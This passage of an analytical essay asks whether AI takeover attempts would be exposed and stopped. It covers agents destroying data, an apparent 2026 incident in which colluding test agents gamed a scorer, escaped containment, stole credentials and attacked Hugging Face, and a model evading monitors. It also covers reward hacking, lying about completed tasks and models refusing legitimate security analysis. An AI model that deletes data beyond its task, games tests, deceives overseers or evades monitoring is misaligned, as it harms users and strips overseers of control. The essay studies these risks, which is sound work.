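Three things limit what the sharp drop shows. Each extension could add several steps, so the tasks may have grown faster than the graph's scale suggests. The two models tested, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, are also far behind today's best. Finally, Wang, Bai and colleagues call a failure irreversible if the agent did not recover, but they did not test whether it could have.

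### Permanent damage in successful runs

Rahman and colleagues also searched for unsafe actions, including in runs where the agent had completed its task. They found 65, and 75% were irreversible. The tasks required none of them, and in 97% of cases the agent did not acknowledge any risk. The most common unsafe actions were overwriting files (19), deleting data (17) and destroying databases (13). One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. That directory held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks, but the run still counted as solved.

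Two AI judges disagreed about how many of the roughly 1,150 solved runs included an irreversible, destructive action. Their counts ranged from 3 to 14, or about 0.3% to 1.2%.

Comparing irreversible actions with the number of mistakes is more useful for estimating what share of mistakes would be fatal. There were about 49 irreversible actions and nearly 7,000 wrong steps, or about one irreversible action for every 140 wrong steps. If one mistake in 140 were fatal, a plan with ten mistakes would survive 93% of the time, but a million-step plan with 10,000 mistakes would almost certainly fail.

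This ratio is a very rough guide. The runs came from benchmarks, and nearly three-quarters were terminal tasks, so they are not a random sample of what agents do for companies. The search for unsafe actions began with keywords and could have missed some. More than half of the unsafe actions it found were in steps that annotators had labelled correct because those steps helped with the task or at least didn't hinder it.

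A bigger problem with using the ratio is that these actions were irreversible for the user. The agent that wiped the experiment still built its project. If an AI with a secret plan destroyed somebody else's files, that would set the plan back only if the plan needed those files. The owner might start asking questions, but that would make the mistake a revealing one.

Newer models complete many more tasks but can still do damage along the way. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave 150 coding tasks to leading agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The agents completed 95% of the tasks on average, but only 37% without causing the harm that each test checked for. In one task, an agent had to write a script that added the contents of one file to another and was safe to run more than once. The agent prevented duplicates by emptying the first file, which nobody had asked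 it to touch.

The 37% doesn't measure how often agents cause harm in everyday work. To build the benchmark, the researchers kept adjusting ordinary tasks until a weaker agent both completed the task and did harm, then selected the best 150 of 1,046 such cases. The test does show that stronger models fell for most of the same traps. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) found data loss in 31.1% of roughly 550 incidents involving coding assistants. Its sample included only failures, so that figure doesn't measure how often the assistants lose data in everyday work either.

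### Deleted databases and missing backups

Deployed agents have destroyed valuable data several times this year. In April, an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds, as Mallett (2026) reported in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*. In *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, Smith (2026) identifies the company as PocketOS and writes that the agent also deleted the backups that would normally be used to restore the data.

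In July, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test version and destroyed it, and backups saved only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026) in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (roughly, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that erased a finished television season weeks before release. The production reportedly lost months of work, and the show was unable to air.

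A complete backup that the agent couldn't reach would probably have made all three losses recoverable. An AI planning a takeover could keep such backups of its own files. It would have a harder time recovering things it can't copy, such as a person's trust or its access to a particular building.

An agent can also make a mistake worse by trying to repair it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that was trying to undo a small error when it mistook the developer's home directory for a temporary copy and wiped it.

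We can't estimate from these stories how often deletions are permanent, because a deletion rarely makes the news when somebody restores the database from a backup in ten minutes.

### How much it helps to undo

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, built a system that saves the state of the environment before each action so that agents can return to an earlier point in a task. From time to time, or when the agent triggers a review, a second model assesses whether the current attempt is making progress. If it isn't, the system picks an earlier point and restores the environment and the agent's record of events to that point, but keeps notes on what went wrong.

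The recovery method was tested with three models on simulated household chores, simulated science experiments and GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. Depending on the model, its average success rate was 3.04 to 6.57 percentage points higher than the best competing method's. The largest gain was with DeepSeek-V3, where it scored 69.43% and the best competing method scored 62.86%. An older rollback method scored 47.72% with the same model, well below an agent with no special recovery method. So rolling back at the wrong time or to the wrong place can do an agent more harm than good.

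The overall gain combines the effects of undoing actions and keeping notes. The researchers also tested each separately with DeepSeek-V3 on the science experiments.

| | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No special recovery | 67.89% |
| Notes only | 70.48% |
| Undoing only | 69.37% |
| Undoing and notes | 76.75% |

Undoing actions helped little unless the agent also remembered why it had failed. For an agent that already kept notes, undoing eliminated about a fifth of the remaining failures. This useful but modest gain came in simulations where the system could restore everything perfectly, but some real-world actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

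Many errors would also recur after a rollback. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough to fix 35 of their 95 failed runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have made the same mistake again.

Another approach is to make several attempts and keep the best. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, to judge whether a run had gone wrong. When Scout chose among several attempts at each task in a terminal benchmark, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2%, nearly halving the failures. General-purpose models were much worse at finding errors, and none of the six tested could locate the first mistake in more than a third of the software or terminal runs. Choosing the best attempt also requires a fresh copy of the environment each time. This is possible when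 an AI is writing a program, but not when it is bribing an official, because it can't undo the failed attempts.

### A million steps without an error

If mistakes are hard to repair, an AI could try to catch them before it acts. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system that did this for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and the system made every one correctly. It gave each move to a separate call of a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, and sampled answers until one had appeared three more times than any other. It threw out answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were often signs of confusion.

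Suppose that the model gives the right answer with probability p, that there is only one plausible wrong answer, and that the votes are independent. If an answer wins once it is k votes ahead, the chance of completing all s steps is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s).

With an error rate of one in a thousand, taking a single vote per step gives practically no chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only slightly more votes per step.

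An AI with a small error rate can become almost perfectly reliable by using more computing power for voting. This is a serious problem for the simplest form of the reliability objection, which multiplies that error rate over millions of steps. Voting happens before the AI acts, so it protects against irreversible mistakes as well as recoverable ones.

But the Towers of Hanoi is unusually well suited to this method. The researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps in advance. The model could see the entire puzzle, and each step was easy enough that its most likely answer was the right one.

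When that last condition fails, voting makes things worse. If the model has a 40% chance of getting a step right, requiring a lead of three votes cuts its chance to 23%, and requiring a lead of ten cuts it to less than 2%. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found such steps in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places. Most moves were easy, but the model o4-mini got a few wrong more than half the time. With 13 pieces on each side, the solution takes 195 moves, yet voting on one move at a time never solved it.

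Because the model worked on each move in isolation, it also could not detect and correct an earlier error. Pushkin and Abbé therefore had it predict eight moves ahead whenever the votes disagreed, so that a bad move might lead to a visible contradiction. This raised success on the 195-move puzzle to 76%. Different moves were hard for different models, which suggests that a mixed group could do better still.

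A takeover plan would probably contain both kinds of step. Voting could make copying files or checking calculations extremely reliable. But an AI that misjudges how a general will react to a threat may make the same misjudgment in every vote. Looking ahead helps only if the AI can predict the general's next moves.

### Agents with nothing to hide

None of these agents was trying to keep a plan secret, so the studies measure recovery and permanent damage but provide almost no evidence about exposure. A rejected command set the terminal agents back a step or two. An agent hiding a plan might repair the same mistake just as quickly, but the failed attempt could remain in a log. In at least 92 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the agent never touched a shared or outside system, so hardly anyone could have become suspicious.

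Secrecy might also make recovery harder. The software agents did well because tests showed them when something was broken. A hidden agent could still test its code, but no test would show whether an administrator had begun to suspect it. It might also have to do without some of the best methods of avoiding errors. Solving the 20-disk puzzle, for example, took more than three million calls to a model, which someone would have to pay for.

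The agents that deleted company databases behaved very differently from how a scheming AI would. The Cursor agent apologised, and Claude Opus 5 reported that the database was gone and took the blame.

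## Whether people notice and understand a revealing mistake

Unlike the benchmark runs, an incident in the summer of 2026 shows how people respond when AI agents give themselves away. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents did many things that nobody had authorised, and left a detailed record of them.

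Two detailed accounts came out on August 26, a technical report by OpenAI and an outside investigation by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and studied mainly the week from July 7 to July 13. They did not check OpenAI's account of what happened before and after that week, which is the main source for the history of the missed warnings.

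The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Many of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked hopeless.

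The agents looked for ways to cheat. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview about the investigation, within four hours of setting up their main message board they had a method that worked on every task. But they had read a paper describing the test and believed that an AI would check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's version had no such check. The agents spent several more days trying to fool the check they expected, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

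### Three warnings before the attack

Agents had been leaving one another notes since May 12, using an internal service that supplied them with software packages. By May 26, some had also used it to reach the internet. Around then, an OpenAI team saw an agent using this message board and noticed internet access that the rules did not allow. OpenAI admits that it did not yet understand what this meant for its ability to contain its models. Nearly six weeks later, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board.

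The second warning came on June 27, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the package service. A monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network. Responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The staff on call did not think the activity was serious enough to act on, and advised that the run did not need to stop. One likely reason is that probing a network looks fairly normal in a test of hacking.

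Late on July 4, the agents used the package service so heavily that it crashed. Responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken administrator control. They treated the incident as a break-in to one piece of software. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness they had found and built a fresh copy, which happened to erase the message board. OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight and had started a new message board by the next afternoon.

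People noticed all three warnings, yet the agents still got into Hugging Face on July 11. If each warning had an independent 80% chance of making people stop the agents for good, the chance of all three failing would be less than 1%. If each had a 30% chance, it would be 34%. The incident is therefore good evidence that OpenAI did not respond reliably to such warnings at the time, but we can't conclude much more from it. The failures weren't really independent, because the responders in July might have reacted differently if they had known what their colleagues saw in May. We also know about this case partly because the early warnings failed, and we would probably never hear about a company that stopped its agents after their first strange message.

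OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning and flag misconduct, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had already used the incident to improve its monitoring. An earlier alert would also have helped only if responders had taken it more seriously than the one in June.

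### Two companies with half the story

Hugging Face reacted faster than OpenAI. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. On July 16 it announced that AI agents had attacked it, though nobody yet knew whose they were. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's own data.

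On July 19, at 12:03 UTC, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual use of credentials. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took administrator control of a research cluster. The response was correct and came the same day, but it was slow compared with how quickly the agents acted.

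Wider containment followed on July 20. That day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own clean-up. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

Fifty-four days passed between the first sighting and the start of containment, but once OpenAI was investigating in earnest, it connected its agents to the attack in about a day. It had some luck, since Hugging Face had noticed and announced the intrusion. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cotra, asked whether the public would ever have heard about the agents if they had attacked only OpenAI. Cotra replied that no standard or compulsory process exists for reporting such incidents.

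It took much longer to understand the scale. When the outside investigation began in late July, Cotra expected something far smaller. The investigators checked their data by picking random messages from the board and trying to trace them to the agents that wrote them, and found that their first set of transcripts covered only about 30% of the agents involved. The agents' large joint projects became clear only after OpenAI ran a broader search, which captured well over 90% of the message board activity. Without that check, the investigators might have described a much smaller incident.

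Wijk and colleagues also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which made mistakes that they sometimes took a while to catch. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. They did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying about the transcripts, but doubt that they would have noticed if it had lied.

### No informants among 1,200 agents

None of the agents told a human about the hacking. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six in which an agent considered doing so. One agent decided that reporting wasn't its task, and another that there was no user to tell. Cotra points out that the agents had internet access and could have sent an email. Some agents refused to join in because they thought the hacking was wrong, but they didn't report it either.

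This counts against the idea that one agent in a large group would soon expose the rest. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1% chance of telling someone, the chance that all of them kept quiet would be about 6 in a million. Even a 5% chance of silence would require each agent's chance of telling to be about 0.25% or lower. But about 95% of the attackers ran on the same internal model, so their choices were not independent, and their silence may be better described as the same decision made many times.

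A clear way to report might have made a difference. Vaid's experiments gave agents a way to report the faulty test, and Claude Opus 5.5 used it. The July agents had no such obvious way to report. They were noticed because they did so much. They scanned a network, crashed a service and used credentials in unusual ways.

### What METR had expected

In May, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for them. METR concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says more specifically that agents could not hide a sizeable rogue deployment from an active investigation, or keep it running if the company made shutting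 it down a high priority.

David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a hostile Claude. According to *Landmark new METR report* (Wiblin, 2026), he found that Anthropic's monitoring could easily miss any one hostile act. But an AI would need many such acts to achieve much, and Rein expected the company to catch it within a few days, or weeks at most. Each act is another chance of getting caught, so the odds of avoiding detection compound as in the formula p^N.

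METR also found that agents were bad at stealth. They disguised suspicious commands in ways that made them stand out more, gave incoherent justifications, and attracted attention by checking whether their sabotage had worked. Rein wrote 32 strategies for getting past Anthropic's monitoring, half of them effective. The company's best internal models did little better than chance at telling which ones were effective.

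This fits OpenAI's experience quite well as a forecast of when people would notice something. Staff saw odd behaviour two weeks after the first note in May, one day after agents gained administrator access in June, and 11 days after agents got back onto the internet in July. But METR's conclusion about hiding assumed an active investigation. People investigate only if they think there is something to find, and until July 19 OpenAI's responders had looked into separate faults rather than a large group of agents working together.

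Rein's estimate was for Anthropic, so the comparison with OpenAI is not exact. OpenAI had also started the tests itself, so its agents were not strictly a rogue deployment, although they later ran code on other companies' machines without permission. The delay is more worrying because these agents made far less effort to hide from people than Rein's imaginary Claude would have, yet lasted longer than Rein expected it to.

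### If the agents had thought about people

Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that this might be the clearest warning shot people ever get. The agents were capable enough to do serious damage, but showed almost no interest in hiding their actions from humans.

The agents tried hard to hide what they did from the scorer. In at least 96 transcripts, an agent appears to run one command when it really ran another. Every case Wijk and colleagues found was a small and fairly obvious test, though they could have missed subtler ones. By comparison, the agents' attempts to deceive people were rare and weak. In one of the clearest, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description.

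Cotra thinks this indifference to people probably depended on the circumstances. Models from the same family work as chatbots and understand people well enough to give them relationship advice. The agents seem to have learned about the strict scorer from a paper. Cotra expects that they would have tried just as ambitiously to fool humans if they had read there that humans would look for cheating. Later agents may take more notice of people anyway, for example because companies include more human judgment in training. They could then take over some of a company's computing power without attacking an outsider who might raise the alarm.

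This would be hard to test because OpenAI has shut down the main model involved. Even if the agents had wanted to deceive people, METR's findings from the spring suggest they would have done it badly. Many agents wanted to hide past cheating from the scorer by erasing the evidence, but the investigators had seen none manage even that by July 13. Deceiving people would also have required hundreds of agents to be discreet, when they were struggling to keep out of one another's way.

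But the agents might not have needed to be very discreet. If they had sent fewer requests, the package service might not have crashed on July 4. In June, staff let the run continue without any agent having to persuade them.

Agents sometimes deceive people directly. SoftwareSeni's *AI model risk and rogue agents* describes incidents involving the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. Agents invented identities, talked software maintainers into approving their code, and edited their earlier activity to make it look harmless. Nobody had told them to lie. This is weak evidence, because it is a second-hand account on a company's blog. If it is accurate, the maintainers were judging a story the agents had made up, which is a different problem from the one OpenAI's responders faced. Those responders saw the suspicious behaviour itself but underestimated it.

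### A test score or a bid for power

The agents in the July attack may have had no hostile intent for anyone to discover, which would be less alarming. OpenAI attributes the attack to reward hacking. Many agents knew that the attack went beyond their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not have time to check the results carefully.

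| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

If the agents mainly wanted a better score, the staff who let the run continue in June may have understood that motive quite well. Their mistake was to think it was safe to let such agents carry on. In that case, we can also learn less from the incident about takeover attempts, because an AI that wanted power might leave different evidence.

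But it might not look very different. Two-thirds of the agents were interested in gaining shared infrastructure or credentials, which an AI planning a takeover would also want. Cotra sees this general interest in gaining capabilities as one reason the July agents were more worrying than earlier cheats. The agents were also sometimes willing to risk failing their own tasks to help the group, which is strange behaviour for an agent that cares only about its own score. However, some of those agents already believed the scorer would fail them, so they thought they had little to lose.

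METR's *Progress Report* found that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped limits when tasks were hard, but outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The July attack was egregious, but I would not count it as a clear exception because the agents seem to have sought access mainly to pass a test.

Even people who can read an agent's reasoning may disagree about its motive. OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues judged that only about 30 of the 100 agents mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' records, and that about 60 mainly wanted to understand the scorer or get its code. The two accounts came out on the same day and drew on many of the same records.

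Notes between agents are particularly easy to misread. *An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a Reuters report about an earlier incident in which an OpenAI agent left instructions, apparently for future versions of itself, on escaping the company's restrictions. The post says it is tempting to see this as collusion between agents, but asks for more details. OpenAI investigated and found that agents often wrote notes in shared systems to help them remember things or to test the system. Other agents then found the notes and realised they could use them to collaborate. Notes that look like evidence of collusion may therefore have been written for another purpose, even if they later lead to it.

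### When cheating is common

If AIs cheat routinely, people may mistake a hostile act for ordinary cheating. Wiblin reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one hard programming task. GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, up from 7% for the previous model. Companies report much lower rates overall, because cheating is this common only when tasks are very hard or impossible.

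Suppose that for every hostile agent that breaks out of its limits to gain power, 1,000 others break out to cheat for a better score. An investigator who knows only that an agent has broken out should put the chance that it is hostile at about 0.1%. How much further evidence raises that chance depends on how many times more likely the evidence is if the agent is hostile than if it is only cheating.

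| How much likelier the evidence is if the agent is hostile | Chance of hostility with 1,000 cheats per hostile act | Chance of hostility with 100 cheats per hostile act |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1% | 9% |
| 100 times | 9% | 50% |
| 1,000 times | 50% | 91% |

Password theft is now fairly weak evidence that an agent is hostile, because agents steal passwords to pass tests. Written reasoning about taking power would be much stronger evidence, as would an action that could not possibly help with the agent's task. The table also suggests that reducing reward hacking would make hostile acts easier to recognise, even if it did not make any AI less hostile.

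For now, companies can often read an agent's reasoning. METR found that the most advanced models still reason in ordinary language on hard tasks, so monitoring is likely to work. In July, the agents wrote openly about cheating. Cotra warns that this advantage may not last. If a company shelves a model because its reasoning revealed bad behaviour and then tries a slightly different training method, the new model may behave just as badly but reveal less. A hostile AI could also gather access only during hard tests, when cheating would be the obvious explanation.

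However, people can stop an agent before they know its motive. If there is a 1% chance that it is hostile, a pause is worthwhile whenever letting a hostile agent continue would do more than 100 times as much harm as the pause. Pausing a test usually does very little harm. The responders in June could have stopped the run while still believing that the agents were only trying to get a better score. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects a pause unless responders can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

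## Whether exposure stops the AI

The last factor in the formula for the fatal share is the chance that people's response is enough to stop the AI. People might only stop the agents that are running, or they might also withdraw the model behind them. The developer might change how it builds AI, or governments might restrict AI development as a whole. Each step stops more than the one before, but a similar plan could survive any of them.

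| What people do | How a similar plan could continue |
|---|---|
| Stop the running agents | The developer starts the same model again |
| Withdraw the model | Another model has similar aims, or uses what the first one left behind |
| Change how the developer builds AI | The changes only hide the problem, or other developers have it too |
| Restrict AI development | Copies are already beyond anyone's control, or some country ignores the restriction |

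After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company stopped them, shelved the main model and changed some of its methods. General limits on AI development are still only proposals.

### Stopping the agents and shelving the model

Stopping agents achieves little if the same model is soon running again, as happened when OpenAI resumed its tests on July 7. OpenAI went much further after the alert on July 19. According to its technical report, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. By July 23 the company had shut down all known work involving the model's family and locked away the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model and of models derived from it.

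Even so, on July 29 OpenAI found and shut down one more version from the same family. Hardly anyone was using it, and it may have done no harm. But an AI with a hidden plan might need only one overlooked copy to continue it.

Shelving a model also doesn't remove what it leaves behind. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model for a separate test found keys and code from the earlier break-in and used them to regain administrator access. They didn't need to share any long-term aim with the earlier agents to do this. If a hostile AI had prepared that access, its successor could have carried out a large part of the plan by accident.

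GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran about 5% of the attackers, remained on sale. OpenAI had some reason to treat it differently, because customers use it with safeguards that the tests lacked. OpenAI found that models could be over 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. The main model was a research prototype that only a few staff used, so OpenAI could withdraw it without taking anything away from customers. The July response therefore doesn't show that a company would withdraw a popular product as quickly.

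### A short pause and a new model

On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI now also required monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or tests. It estimated that this monitoring increased the computing power needed to run the models by about 20%.

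Eight days later, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that the largest run was still on hold. It restarted that run on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). On September 3, 44 days after admitting that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it released GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model it had made widely available.

Only part of Astra's delay was a response to the attack, in which Astra had not taken part. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that OpenAI was slowing Astra's development because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities.

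A quick return to work would be reasonable if OpenAI had fixed the problem, and it has some evidence of progress. It built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether models would attack surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned work. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, though a test modelled on the July attack can't show how Astra would respond to a very different opportunity to misbehave.

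But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is harder to monitor. Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it could avoid detection when testers told it to underperform. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI asked the model to evade its monitors, so it doesn't show that Astra would evade them unprompted. Still, a developer can make a model behave better while making its next revealing mistake harder to spot.

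OpenAI's changes also did not directly affect other companies' models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-ins by their own models in the weeks after the attack. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control, but it weakened that promise in February, arguing that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe if less careful ones continued.

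Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was more hopeful. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she called the August pause a positive sign and said companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. The article points out that nothing guarantees they will.

### If successors keep trying

Suppose that hostile AIs make one attempt after another. Each attempt succeeds with probability s, and each failure leads people to end such attempts for good with probability r. The chance that an AI eventually wins is then

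s / (s + (1 − s)r).

With a 5% chance of success per attempt, the result depends heavily on how people respond to failures.

| Chance that a failure leads people to end the attempts for good | Chance that an AI eventually wins |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 2% | 72% |

So people could catch and stop 95% of attempts and still probably lose, if they rarely did more than stop the agents involved.

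A ban might not be necessary, though. If the first attempt had a 5% chance of success and developers learned enough from each failure to halve the next attempt's chance, the AIs' overall chance of winning would stay just under 10%, however many attempts they made. But if new models were so much more capable that the chance would otherwise double each time, those lessons would only keep it at 5% per attempt, and an AI would eventually win.

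### Chernobyl, airports and Hugging Face

titotal expects a much stronger response than a two-week pause. In the 2024 post on early attacks, titotal called it "utterly absurd" to think that people would survive several attempts to conquer the world and then carry on as usual. The post gives two historical comparisons. The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed about 3,000 people and led to two decades of stricter airport security. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 helped to hold back nuclear power for decades, despite a fairly low death toll. titotal thinks that even a deadly accident could turn people against AI, because the public would not care much whether the company called it a glitch.

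Both comparisons also show the limits of such responses. People kept flying after 2001, and Chernobyl's last working reactor ran until December 2000. Countries that gave up nuclear power could burn coal or gas instead, and they had little reason to fear that a neighbour with more reactors would overpower them. AI companies and governments, however, worry about falling behind. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each may be better off if all slow down but worse off if it slows down alone.

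The July attack led many people to call for a slower pace, or at least for the means to impose one. On July 28, staff at the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help develop tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included senior executives. According to thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI also said that AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to pace it.

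Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September and called for a slowdown. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed laws that would let the government block risky training runs and make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause.

Congress has a more limited proposal before it, the AI Kill Switch Act. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted its role. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the draft is dated July 13, so they had begun work on it before the public knew about the attack. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow or shut down those systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order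 them to do so. This would make it easier to stop agents and withdraw a model, but it would not stop a developer from training another.

The bill might not have covered the July attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill applies to systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents in "structured testing". The attack began in a test, and the model mainly responsible was not for sale. Developers would also have 15 days to report an incident, while the agents' main attack on Hugging Face took about three days. In late November the bill was still in committee, though Lieu hoped Congress would pass it before the session ended.

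On November 24, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They described unreleased models as difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders wanted to stop training new models, while others thought the problem could be fixed. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back and had already delayed one model's early training to improve security.

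The companies were also debating whether to keep their strongest models internal. That would protect the public from some dangers, but it would not have prevented the July attack, because the main model involved was already internal.

More than four months after the attack, the main concrete changes were still ones companies had made voluntarily. titotal's prediction could still hold, because it concerns repeated takeover attempts. In an imagined history in the same post, governments ban most AI development only after several deadly attacks spread over years. Past governments have also acted at different speeds. The United States created a new airport security agency within ten weeks of September 11, while Italy voted against nuclear power about a year and a half after Chernobyl. But the response to this attack is evidence against expecting one frightening incident, with no deaths, to halt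 AI development.

### If an attempt were clearly hostile

A clear attempt to seize power could produce a much stronger response than the July attack did. The July agents were trying to pass a test. Nobody died, and OpenAI's customers lost no data. OpenAI could plausibly describe the problem as a fault in training that it knew how to reduce. That explanation would be less reassuring if an AI had killed someone while trying to take over a government.

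But a hostile AI could be much harder to stop than the July agents, which had no plan for what to do when OpenAI shut them down. An AI that expected people to turn against it might have hidden copies of itself, or spent months becoming too useful to switch off. It could also argue that the evidence against it was a misunderstanding, and people who depended on it might want to believe that.

People might need help from AI to investigate, too. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that when Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the July attack, Claude models refused because the records contained working attack code. The team had to use GLM 5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own computers. That was an inconvenience in July, but if people suspected that many models shared the same hostile aims, they might not know which ones they could trust to examine the evidence.

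*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, illustrates how the same exposure could lead to opposite results. Researchers at an invented company, OpenBrain, find signs that its best model, Agent-4, is working against them. The evidence is worrying but inconclusive, and a Chinese competitor is only a few months behind. The story then splits into two endings.

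In one ending, the company makes superficial fixes and keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor that serves Agent-4's aims. AIs eventually wipe out humanity. In the other, the company restricts Agent-4, brings in outside experts and confirms that it has been lying. The company then shuts Agent-4 down and returns to models whose reasoning is easier to follow. A story can't show how likely either ending is, but this one shows why predicting that people will discover the deception isn't enough. The researchers make the same discovery in both endings, and the outcome depends on whether their superiors accept the sacrifices needed to act on it.

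### When exposure comes too late

Exposing an AI helps only while regaining control is, in Gruetzemacher's terms, extremely costly rather than impossible. Once it is impossible, everyone might know what the AI had done and still be unable to stop it, so an AI with a decisive strategic advantage would have little reason to hide.

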